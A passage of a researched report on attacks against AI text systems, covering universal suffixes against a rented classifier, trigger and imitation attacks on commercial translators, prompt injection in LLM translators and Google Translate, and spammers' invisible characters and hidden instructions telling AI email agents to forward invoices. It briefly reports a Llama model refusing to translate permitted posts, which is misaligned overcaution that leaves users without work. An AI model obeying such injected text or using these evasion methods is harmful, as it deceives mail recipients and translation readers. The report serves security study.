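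Most suffixes transferred much less well. The average over all 72 pairs was 18%, and the rate was below 20% in 51 of them. Without the suffix from the research papers, the other eight would average at most about 13%. The result of 90% to 100% is therefore evidence that one suffix can work on many tasks, but it is not typical.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who uses one suffix on an unfamiliar application without testing it first should expect a result closer to the average. But an attacker with an account can try several suffixes on their own questions and keep the one that works most widely.

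### When many applications rent one model

Wittel and Wu saw variety among spam filters as a protection. Applications that rent the same model lose some of that variety, so a suffix found on one might work on another. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that use Jev, which found that content filtering was one of the main uses. TypeSafe also encourages developers to put the model between untrusted text and other systems. Its developer guide *Classifying RAG passages* describes a program that uses Jev to score passages retrieved by a search, then uses the scores to decide which to pass to another model. A planted suffix could make that program discard a useful passage or pass on one it should have rejected.

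The study provides little evidence of how much an application's own wording would protect it, because the researchers wrote the questions for all nine tasks themselves and used the same basic form each time. They didn't attack anyone else's live application, so the transfer rate between real TypeSafe customers is unknown.

### Other tests of Jev and TypeSafe's response

Other researchers have had more success with text that isn't the product of a long search. *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), an article on the French news site Numerama, reports that the security company HiddenLayer found an advertising banner was enough to divert a web-browsing program that relied on Jev. This doesn't contradict the 10,240 failed injections, because choosing what to do on a web page is a different task from deciding whether an email mentions a course. But it does mean those failures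 don't show that Jev resists injections in general.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) is a broader test, with twelve attack methods that use Jev's answers to search for weaknesses. Reviewers discarded 28% of its 7,802 attack texts, keeping the 5,586 for which the right answer hadn't changed. This high discard rate shows why Liu and colleagues' forbidden words were useful, though their rule also excluded attacks that mention the subject without changing the answer.

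Liu and colleagues discuss nine other studies that attack Jev, including *JevAdvBench*. Most prepare a separate text for each input. One found that adding a single punctuation mark made Jev accept wrong answers when a developer used it for grading. They report that none of the nine tested whether one suffix works across several tasks, so Liu and colleagues' transfer result is still supported by only one study of one version of the model.

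Liu and colleagues reported their findings to TypeSafe before publication, including the suffixes and the exact inputs needed to repeat the tests. TypeSafe doesn't appear to have replied publicly. TypeSafe's *Jev*, which announces a newer version, 1.14.0, mentions neither the attack nor a fix and probably came out before the study.

A shared model has the advantage that TypeSafe could fix the weakness for all its customers at once, but customers can choose which version they use. TypeSafe said it would keep version 1.13.0 available for a while and give 60 days' warning before retiring it. Applications that stay on 1.13.0 would remain exposed even if a newer version resisted the suffixes.

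## Attacks on commercial translators

A year after the 2019 paper on universal triggers, its first author tested the idea on translators. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) attacked the live translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They found phrases that, when added after almost any sentence, could spoil its translation. The attacks worked in April 2020, but Google has since moved to a different kind of model, so the phrases themselves are obsolete. The study is still the most direct evidence that a universal trigger can work on a commercial translator.

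### Copying the services

The researchers could see each service's translations but not its probabilities or internals. They therefore first built imitation models from each service's German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences in a public collection.

They measured the quality of the copies with BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference, usually one written by a person. It starts from the share of words in the translation that also appear in the reference (p₁), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃, p₄):

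BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. On news articles, the copy of Google scored 31.5 and Google itself 32.0. The copies of Bing and Systran were also within 0.6 of the originals. On Nepali to English, a pair with much less training text, the copy of Google scored 22.0, Google 22.1 and the best public system 15.1.

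An attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original service, and two translators can get the same quality score while making different mistakes. Wallace and colleagues therefore also calculated BLEU between each copy and the service it imitated, and got 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. Two models they trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. The comparison is rough because that test used a smaller German-to-English task, but the copies seem to have learned much of each service's particular behaviour.

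An attacker doesn't need to know the service's design or training data either. In trials on their own models, the researchers used a different type of network for the copy and different sentences for the queries. The copy needed three times as much data but scored 33.8, compared with 34.6 for the original.

The researchers estimated that the data needed to train a copy of a commercial translator could cost as little as $10. This assumes that a program feeds sentences to a free web page, at five seconds each, on the cheapest rented machines (6,207 machine hours at $0.0016 an hour). It also assumes that the page accepts millions of sentences, though the researchers noted that many public demos had no limit. Translating the same sentences through the official paid interfaces would have cost $6,000 at Bing and $12,803 at Google. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy.

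### Two phrases for almost any sentence

The researchers had white-box access to their own copies, so they could run a gradient search much like the one for classifiers. Write x for a sentence, y for the copy's translation of it, and t for a phrase added after x. Both universal attacks use

L(t) = −log P(y | x; t)

This loss is small if the copy still assigns high probability to its original translation despite the added phrase. The search started from seven random tokens.

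To find a trigger, they made L as large as possible, which drives the translation away from the original translation. To find a "universal suffix dropper", they made L as small as possible, which favours a phrase that leaves the translation unchanged. A translator can repeat its original translation only by leaving the phrase out, and it often left out whatever came after the phrase as well.

The trigger for Systran was one German word repeated seven times, added to the end of a sentence. The researchers compared Systran's translations with and without the trigger, using a score on which 100 means that the original translation was fully preserved. Translating the added tokens as well did not lower the score. The trigger reduced it to 5.46, while two different sets of seven random tokens reduced it to 62.2 and 58.8. Random tokens therefore also changed the translations considerably, but the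 trigger left almost nothing of the original. The score measures how much a translation changed, not whether it became wrong, but the published examples are nonsense.

The researchers tested the suffix dropper on Bing. They paired each of ten harmless openings, such as a sentence about tennis, with each of ten endings that resembled secret messages, such as an instruction to go to the docks at five, and put the phrase between them. In 76 of the 100 texts, Bing's translation left out both the phrase and the ending, or had only punctuation in their place. This result is a little less solid than the one for Systran, because the texts reuse the same 20 openings and endings and the paper gives no figure for random phrases.

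### Attacks on one sentence at a time

The researchers also tried two input-specific attacks. One changed a few tokens of a sentence to turn a chosen word in the translation into its opposite. The other scrambled a malicious sentence into nonsense that the copy still translated the same way. In a related example, a small change to a plea for help in heat of over 100°F (about 38°C) made Google translate the temperature as 22°C.

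| Service | Opposite word: success on the copy | Opposite word: transfer to the service | Nonsense: success on the copy | Nonsense: transfer to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates count only attacks that had already worked on the copy. The opposite-word attack worked on 87.5% of sentences on the copy, and 22.0% of those attacks transferred to Google, so it worked against Google on about 19% of all the sentences. Imitating Google still helped. When the researchers prepared attacks on an ordinary translation model instead, only 8.8% transferred to Google, about half as many as from the copy.

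The two kinds of attack had different goals, so the universal phrases' apparently much higher success rate isn't directly comparable with the 11% to 23% for tailored attacks. A tailored attack succeeded only if the real service produced the intended wording, while any error counted as a success for the Systran trigger. The paper also doesn't report how many other phrases the researchers tried on the live services.

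Universal attacks took extra computing time and the researchers had to check the results by hand, so they measured each attack on only one service. They say all three services were susceptible to every type of attack, but they give no success rate for either universal attack on Google, the trigger on Bing or the dropper on Systran. They reported the weaknesses to all three companies and sent them a proposed defence against copying.

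### When the translator can follow instructions

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether one plain sentence could stop language models from translating. They used 817 factual questions in English, along with machine translations into German, French, Romanian and Russian. Before each question, they added a sentence in the same language telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. The models included GPT-3 and Llama 2, both long superseded.

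BLEU was a poor way to detect a successful attack. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23. An output that answered the question instead of translating it, claiming that Australia had banned no films for being offensive, scored 39 because it shared more words with the reference. The researchers therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark. This measure is also crude, because a model that copies the question without translating it passes.

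When the models translated into English, an average of 90% to 93% of their outputs ended with a question mark without the attack, and 63% to 76% with it. When they translated out of English, the share fell from 71–75% to 49–55%. The models were thus more likely to stray from the task when the question was in English, even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question distracts a model more in the language it knows best.

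Larger models weren't reliably safer. When GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT translated attacked questions from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at a middle size and then fell sharply at the largest. Two later models of that largest size didn't have this problem, and for Llama 2 a single sample translation in the prompt prevented the decline.

### The tests on WMT 2024 entries

Later that year, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) repeated the experiment on systems entered in WMT, an annual conference where research groups and companies compare their translators. The systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, models tuned for translation, and four commercial online services that the organisers did not name.

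The researchers used five fixed formats. The first was a direct instruction like the earlier one. The other four presented a finished translation and then announced a new task, so that the original task would seem complete. Two of these included a sample answer, and two used JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. In the table, "neither" is the remainder after subtracting translations and answers.

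| Type of system | Translated without an attack | Translated despite a direct instruction | Answered after a direct instruction | Neither, direct instruction | Neither, JSON with a sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% | 48% | 46% | 6% | 31% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93% | 65% | 26% | 9% | 14% |
| Other or undisclosed designs | 62% | 40% | 22% | 38% | 63% |
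| Commercial online services | 91% | 76% | 14% | 10% | 17% |

The judge labelled 6% or 7% of outputs as answers even without an attack. A direct instruction therefore raised this rate by only about 7 percentage points for the commercial services, compared with 40 for the general-purpose models.

The judge's classifications are less convincing for the formats that announced a new task. For plain text without a sample answer, it classified 32% of the commercial services' outputs as answers, yet 92% of their outputs ended with a question mark. At least 24% of the outputs must therefore have ended with a question mark and still been classified as answers. Some of these were probably translations that the judge misclassified.

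Two of the language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, let the researchers compare attacks in English with attacks in the expected source language. With the four new-task formats, the share of the commercial services' outputs in the right language was 30 to 65 percentage points lower when the attack was in English. A service set to translate from Czech may have left the English text unchanged, which is a translation failure but doesn't show that it followed the attack's instruction. General-purpose models gave fewer answers when the direct instruction was in English. English is therefore not always the more effective language for an attack, though this doesn't contradict the earlier study, which compared translation into and out of English.

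### The other faults of specialised translators

Training a model to translate evidently helps it resist instructions in the text. But systems with other or undisclosed designs, including conventional translation networks, did worst. They were already weaker, with a BLEU of 24.6 on ordinary questions against 50.0 for the tuned language models, and unusual formats often made them produce text that was neither a translation nor an answer. The trigger for Systran had a similar effect, and being unable to follow instructions doesn't protect a model from this kind of failure.

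A translator can also ignore instructions it should follow. In tests on social media posts, *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Tower, a language model tuned for translation, kept to its own style whatever guidelines it received.

A general-purpose Llama model refused to translate some posts that it treated as offensive. When the guidelines required it to preserve swearing, it refused more often, up to 8% of the time on some datasets.

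Customers want translators that follow instructions about tone, terminology and audience, so developers now train for this. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a Cohere translation model trained on requests in English, the source language and the target language, with many wordings and layouts. Such training could weaken the resistance that specialised models had in 2024 to instructions in the text being translated, unless it also teaches the model to tell these from a customer's request.

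Small models can fail even when nobody attacks them. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters sometimes answered a question it should have translated. Depending on the language, it produced no translation or used the wrong language in 2.4–7.5% of cases. When the user added legitimate instructions about the audience, the range rose to 4.8–45.5%. Further training on Ukrainian alone cut the worst rate, for Javanese, from 45.5% to 7.6%, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce.

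Stronger models have weaknesses too. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that people wrote to break leading translation models. Each example is a separate text, so we can't tell from the collection whether one phrase would work on many inputs.

A later edition of the injection tests is hard to find. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (Haddow, Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) include test suites on gender, legal language, sports terms and informal posts. For 2026, WMT (2026) began to let test-suite writers specify the prompt, which would make it easier to test how an operator's wording affects an attack. Until someone repeats the injection tests, the good results for commercial services apply only to the systems of 2024, before Google Translate adopted Gemini.

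### Google Translate in February 2026

Two months after that change, a Tumblr user entered a question in Chinese in Google Translate's Advanced mode, with an instruction in English on the line below. The service should have translated both, but it sometimes gave an answer in place of the instruction's translation. The WMT tests could not have included this attack, because they allowed only single-line inputs.

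Another user repeated the tests on February 7 in a desktop browser. Most worked, including simple questions about arithmetic and geography. By the user's rough estimate, a question about whether the system was conscious got an answer only about half the time, which suggests that the same input could produce different results.

Other people couldn't reproduce the behaviour, particularly on phones. One of them got an answer in a desktop browser but an ordinary translation when the browser identified itself as a phone, so Google was probably using different translators for different devices. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the problem affected only certain languages.

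Whether the attack worked also depended on the user's location. In *Google Translate PWNED*, the security consultant Paige Haines describes trying a similar prompt in Japanese and getting a normal translation. Advanced mode wasn't available in her region, so her result doesn't show that Google had fixed the problem.

The trick also bypassed some of the model's safety training. The Decoder reports that a user known as Pliny the Liberator used it to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware. The service's output also named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the underlying model, which Haines took as confirmation. The Decoder rightly considers this evidence unreliable, because language models often misidentify themselves.

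### What Google has done since

Google had not commented publicly by February 9, and it doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. Some users could no longer get the trick to work by February 10, but they were using different translators on different devices, so there could have been other causes. Haines expected Google to patch the weakness, but it is unclear whether it did so quietly.

Google's reward programme gave people little reason to report prompt injections and jailbreaks. Under rules announced in October 2025, they don't qualify for a payment, though Google encourages people to report them anyway, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. However, SQ Magazine lists injections hidden in web content among the attacks the programme targets, because they can harm someone other than the person typing.

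Google did fix a weakness of that kind on Android. SC Media's *Android Gemini prompt injection flaw patched by Google* describes a message that asked a harmless question in English and hid a command in Chinese. A recipient who answered "yes" could unknowingly approve the command, such as one to send their contacts to the attacker. The security company SafeBreach reported the flaw in August, and Google fixed it on its servers in November.

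Google doesn't expect to eliminate such attacks. A member of its security team wrote that indirect prompt injection in its office software isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### When one person writes and another reads

In the Google Translate case, the people who entered the instructions also read the results, so they were unlikely to be misled. The risk is greater when an attacker writes the source text and somebody else relies on the translation, because that person usually can't read the original to check it.

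Social media makes this situation common. X replaced Google Translate with its own model, Grok, in June 2025, according to Techish's *The Hilarious (and Wrong) Ways Grok on X Auto-Translates Kenyan Posts* (2025). X can also translate posts automatically, so a stranger's text can reach a translation model without the reader asking for it. Readers then have to open a menu to see the original, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

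The harm from an attack depends partly on whether readers can tell that the translation is wrong. A trigger that turns a translation into nonsense may waste readers' time, but they can see that something is wrong. With a suffix dropper, someone could post a friendly greeting followed by a threat that appears in the original but not in the translation, and nothing would warn readers of the translation that text was missing. An injected instruction could be worse if it made the model write a fluent but false translation. The WMT tests measured only whether models would answer a question, so they don't show how often that would work.

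Moderators could also miss the threat. In a study in the volume edited by Haddow and colleagues, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues found that translating posts before checking them for abuse worked better in 13 of 16 languages than classifiers that had to judge text unlike their training data. On a platform that screens posts this way, a phrase that made the translator drop the abusive part would hide the abuse from even a perfect classifier.

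A failed translation can also harm the person who wrote the original, even without an attack. The Forward reported on a Hebrew post that Grok failed to translate. Some users speculated that the post contained hate speech or an excerpt from *Mein Kampf*, but it only gave credits for a song. An attacker who can add text to someone else's words, for example in a shared document or a quoted post, could deliberately cause such suspicion.

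## What spammers have been observed doing

Researchers and curious users carried out the attacks on Proofpoint, Jev and the translators. Evidence about criminals comes mostly from companies that sell mail security. These companies can study huge amounts of real mail that outsiders never see, but they profit from news of fresh threats and can count only the attacks they recognise.

### Invisible characters in loan offers

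The best-documented case is a phishing campaign that offered business loans and lines of credit. In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), Microsoft describes how it came across the campaign while searching for emails with hidden instructions to AI systems. Attackers can write such instructions in Unicode tag characters, a largely disused set that mirrors the ordinary alphabet but is invisible in most programs.

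The search used a signature, a rule that flags every message with a particular feature. At first it flagged any message that contained a tag character, including harmless mail with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which contain tag characters. Once Microsoft had excluded those flags, most of the messages it still flagged came from mail gateways, mailbox providers and researchers. The signature flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day.

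In the new messages that Microsoft sampled, the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". The recipient still sees "funding", but a filter that searches for that exact word doesn't find it. A classifier that splits text into tokens may receive "fun", an unfamiliar symbol and "ding" instead of a word it has learned to associate with spam. The messages contained no hidden instructions, and the method is a general technique rather than a universal trigger.

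In the first weeks the campaign produced between 1 million and 2.37 million hits each weekday and almost none at weekends. By late March the weekday figure had fallen by about 80%, and after May 15 the technique nearly disappeared. On the first day the messages came from 148 finance-themed domains, none of which accounted for more than about 30,000 hits. The attackers sent most of the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which gave them a good sender reputation.

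### What the signature can't show

A hit means only that a message contained the characters, not that it reached an inbox or that the characters helped it get past the filter. Microsoft reports that other layers of its filter, such as sender reputation, authentication checks and spam classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters. On February 9, the rest would have been roughly 13,000 messages at most. Microsoft doesn't say how many messages it delivered.

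The 99% figure also doesn't show whether the characters got the messages past the filter's text classifier, because a bad sender reputation may have been enough to flag a message. Microsoft doesn't report running the same messages through its text classifier with and without the characters, which would measure their effect. ActiveCampaign ran this test on its own moderation system and told Microsoft that the verdicts were the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the attackers had been sending the campaign through its service for three months.

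The sixtyfold overnight jump in hits shows when the attackers changed their disguise, not a sixtyfold rise in phishing. The security company Fortra had documented the broader campaign before the attackers began using tag characters, and the campaign continued after they stopped using them. Paubox, an email company, cites Microsoft's figure of 8.3 billion phishing emails detected in the first quarter of 2026. Even if every weekday from February 9 to the end of March had matched the peak, the campaign would have made up only about 1% of that total.

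Microsoft doesn't explain why the attackers stopped using tag characters. The characters may have made their mail easier to recognise, because they are so rare in ordinary email that a filter can treat them as a warning sign. A filter can also remove them before analysing the text, which restores the word "funding".

### Hidden stories and borrowed newsletters

Other spammers keep the suspicious words and add harmless ones, a technique called text salting. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such phishing emails between April and July. The visible text promised rewards, points or gift cards that were about to expire. The hidden text contained random stories, chat or project notes, with words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book" to outweigh "rewards" and "expires".

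This is much the same idea as the good-word attacks that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005, but the recipient no longer sees the padding. Spammers could hide a gibberish trigger in the same way. So far, though, they seem to prefer varied text to a fixed passage. Barracuda points out that AI can write a different harmless story for every email at almost no cost, so defenders can't simply block a known passage.

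Barracuda's figure of a million is also a count of detections, and the company gives no delivery rate. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, treats the attacks as harm that has already occurred. Its AI-generated summary adds that AI defences failed to detect the threats effectively. Barracuda's figures don't support that claim, since its researchers counted these emails by detecting them.

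The technique was common before 2026. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, monitored hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025 and saw its use increase. Some hidden text may affect a filter indirectly, for example by making it misidentify the language of the message.

In one case reported by the mail security company Sublime Security, the attacker copied the text of a real newsletter that spam filters were known to let through. If attackers choose newsletters for that reason, they are carrying out a crude black-box search, using somebody else's mailings as test messages. Sublime caught this email because of other signs, such as an urgent tone, suspicious links and a first-time sender. The company thinks that enough hidden text could change an AI filter's verdict if the other signs were weak.

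There is little direct evidence that salting works on such filters. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine a situation in which it would.

### Instructions addressed to a machine

Much of the prompt injection that Sublime Security has reported in real mail is salting by the usual definition. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect prompt injection" for any hidden text meant to change a filter's verdict from malicious to harmless, even a copied newsletter that contains no instructions. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that such attacks made up almost all of the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real mail.

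Some phishing emails contain hidden instructions to language models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025. Its hidden text included irrelevant remarks in several languages and an instruction for any language model reading it to classify the email as benign. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes another phishing email from 2025, whose hidden text resembled instructions to an AI, but the researcher who analysed it couldn't be certain that the attacker intended this.

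Scholten and Filar found a subtler example in an email designed to steal passwords. A passage far below the visible message posed as data from the recipient's browser and imitated an AI's notes. They interpret it as an attempt to distract an AI scanner from the phishing link, though they say part of it could have been a tracking code. Sublime's product detected the email.

The two cases from October 2026 instead targeted the AI assistants that summarise or act on mail after the filter has delivered it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that Barracuda analysed. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction that could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were identical, and the message came from a public-sector domain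 with a trusted spam score, so the attacker apparently used the domain's reputation to get past the filter. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

Sublime observed the other campaign on October 22. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The emails appeared to come from the founders or chief executives of the recipients' companies and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained an instruction, in the kind of invisible tag characters Microsoft had seen in the loan offers, for any AI agent reading the mail to forward the invoice to an address that looked like the accounts department's. The attacker adapted that address to each target, so the instruction was a template rather than one fixed string.

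When Sublime tested the hidden text on several models, some never mentioned it, some included it in their summary, and some flagged it as an attack and included advice to report it. Trent does not report any agent forwarding the invoice, either in these tests or at a targeted company. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* that prompt injection had so far had only a handful of confirmed victims.

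### The same trick in the laboratory

Five years before the loan offers, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested how invisible changes to text affect language systems. They studied four kinds: characters that don't display, lookalike letters from other alphabets, control characters that reorder the displayed text, and control characters that delete what comes before them. A genetic algorithm tried many ways of inserting these, kept the most damaging ones and varied them further. It required no knowledge of the model's internals, but it ran separately for each text, so the attacks were input-specific.

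One change considerably reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless. In one example, a classifier's toxicity rating for an insult dropped from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the insult looked the same on the screen. In another, the reader saw an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation named account 4321. Boucher and colleagues tested open models and commercial services from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. All were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

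Boucher and colleagues note that the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, were already discussing invisible characters in 2018, after finding them in blackmail emails. *Invisible Threats* (2023) mentions a phishing campaign against Office 365 users that hid such characters in web links. The security company IRONSCALES describes a fake payment request in which the sender had replaced letters with look-alikes throughout nearly the entire message.

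The laboratory and field evidence partly complement each other. Boucher and colleagues showed that invisible characters can mislead a model that judges text alone, which can't be inferred from Microsoft's count. But they used a search to decide where to put the characters, while the loan spammers seem to have just split the words that any filter would look for. A model tested on its own also can't use the sender's reputation. Microsoft's filter can also read the words from an image of the message, where characters that don't display have no effect.

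### Do real attackers use optimisation?

None of the spammers described so far is known to have used a trigger found by optimisation. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that this is typical. They say attackers get by with simple tactics, so security staff have had little reason to prioritise defences against more elaborate attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or inputs optimised to fool a model. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, the one the NIST taxonomy describes. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, though the taxonomy gives the number as 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small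 subset of the others, they found tricks known for decades, such as the cropped and blurred images described earlier.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a later study with some of the same authors, calls the 9,000 pages "evasions". That is a little strong, because the detector hadn't cleared them. But according to the paper, the system didn't block doubtful pages straight away, so users could still see them. The researchers showed a selection of such pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most of the participants, including IT experts, while others fooled hardly anyone. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. A phisher therefore has to deceive the user as well as get past the filter, and a visible string of gibberish would make deceiving the user harder.

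The evidence from the detector is also limited. It concerns images of web pages rather than the text of emails, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of only 100 evasive pages. Even if those 100 were a random sample and none involved optimisation, up to about 3% of similar pages could have involved it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

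Other researchers have reached similar conclusions but add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Some turned out to be the work of academics who had attacked real products without malice. The attack on Proofpoint's scores was a similar exercise.

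None of this evidence, therefore, includes a confirmed case of criminals using an optimised trigger. This is some evidence that they do not use them, because mail security companies compete to publish new kinds of attack and would easily spot an odd phrase repeated across thousands of messages. It is weaker evidence if the trigger is fluent or hidden. An analyst who finds a hidden paragraph about a puppy cannot tell from the text whether the spammer asked a chatbot for any harmless story or tested hundreds of stories and kept the one that got through most often.

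### Whether simple tricks will remain enough

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers rarely consider how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

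Searching for a trigger is also hard against a system with several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, whose first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. The outcome depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change made the difference.

But if attackers use simple tricks because they take less effort, they may change methods when those tricks stop working. If filters started to ignore invisible characters and hidden text, for example, a spammer would have to put harmless words where the recipient can see them, and would want as few as possible. Searching carefully for a short phrase that fools the filter would then be worth the effort. Attackers do adapt quickly. Paubox cites Microsoft's finding that they adopted new evasion techniques every month in early 2026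 as filters improved.

An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best. Liu and colleagues found their suffixes for Jev in roughly this way. At Jev's prices, even their universal search on full research papers would have cost only about $6, so money is no longer much of an obstacle where a provider sells access and shows probabilities.

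Still, there is little sign yet that spammers are moving towards optimised triggers. When the loan spammers stopped using tag characters, they continued their campaign with other methods, and Microsoft doesn't describe any of these as an optimised trigger. Graham saw spammers breaking up words in 2002, and versions of the same trick were still in use in 2026, even though filters had improved enormously. AI has also made the simple methods cheaper by supplying as much harmless text as spammers want for free, which gives them less reason to search for a trigger.

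### Fake-news filters and translators

These field reports all concern email or phishing websites. The evidence on invisible characters in fake-news filtering comes from the laboratory. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used Boucher and colleagues' method to tamper with the evidence that an automated fact-checker relies on. The changes tended to fall on names and main verbs, which made the relevant evidence harder for the system to recognise and find. The researchers tested this on their own models, so their results don't show whether anyone does it on a real platform.

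The same literature includes tests on live machine translation services, but no criminal case involving them. *Invisible Threats* cites an earlier attack in which researchers used invisible characters to make Google Translate produce wrong results. Boucher and colleagues replaced one letter of "paypal" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and Google Translate turned the name into the Russian word for "father". They also warned that a government could hide a campaign of incitement from foreign moderators by disrupting both the translation of its posts and the detection of abuse, but they gave no example of a government doing this.

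The lack of such reports is weaker evidence that attacks are not happening than the lack of reports of optimised triggers in email. Many companies sell mail security and publish what they find, but only the platforms can search all their posts for disguised text, and they have less to gain from announcing it. A sabotaged translation is even harder to notice, because a strange result looks like an ordinary mistake. An attack would probably be discovered only if someone who knew both languages compared the two texts and then examined the underlying characters.

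There may also be few attacks to find. Someone spreading a false story on a platform that no longer scans for such stories has no filter to evade, and causing a mistranslation seldom earns an attacker money. The lack of reported cases is equally consistent with attacks being rare and with attacks going unnoticed.

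## What changes when a trigger is published

Nobody has confirmed a case of criminals using a published trigger, so any estimate of publication's effect has to rest on argument and partial evidence. Wallace and colleagues argued in 2019 that once one party has done the work of finding a trigger, anyone can copy it with no effort and use it on many messages without skill or access to the model.

### What a trigger costs to find

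The best figures for the time and cost of a search come from tests on Jev, the decision model that developers can rent. Liu and colleagues report that 2,000 queries on an email took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. At the same speed and price, the 50,000 queries of a universal search would take about an hour and cost roughly $2.50. Both figures are estimates, and long documents would cost more.

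Publishing a Jev suffix therefore saves the next attacker very little money. It mainly spares them the skilled work of finding out that such suffixes exist, writing the search, and checking that the result works on new text.

Publishing the search program also removes most of the need for technical skill, and its effect lasts longer than that of publishing a trigger. Someone who could not have written the program may still be able to run it, and can search for a new trigger after defenders block the old one. Wallace and colleagues released their code in 2019, and so did the researchers who attacked the translators in 2020. Liu and colleagues say they will release theirs.

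Other targets take more effort to attack. Attackers can learn less from a mail filter than from Jev, and to attack a translator they first have to train a copy of it. Wallace and colleagues used chips that Google had donated for research, which criminals can't count on. A published trigger would save attackers the most effort on the big mail filters, but nobody seems to have published one that works on them.

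### Why averages understate the risk

An attacker doesn't have to use a typical trigger. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star* (2021), Heidenreich and Williams searched for triggers that would make the language model GPT-2 take a chosen stance on four topics. They gave the search example sentences for or against a position, ran it 50 times for each combination, and recorded how often each trigger succeeded.

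With sentences in favour of a flat Earth, the average trigger succeeded 17% of the time and the best one 75%. With sentences against it, the average was 6% and the best 55%. Anyone who saw only the 6% average would conclude that the attack had failed. On vaccination and climate change, the average was already between 73% and 88%, so the gap between it and the best triggers, at 100%, was smaller.

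Some of the winning trigger's lead will be luck, because it was picked for having the highest of 50 scores. But luck can't explain most of the lead. The best scores are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per trigger, and a trigger with a true success rate of 6% would almost never succeed in 11 out of 20 trials.

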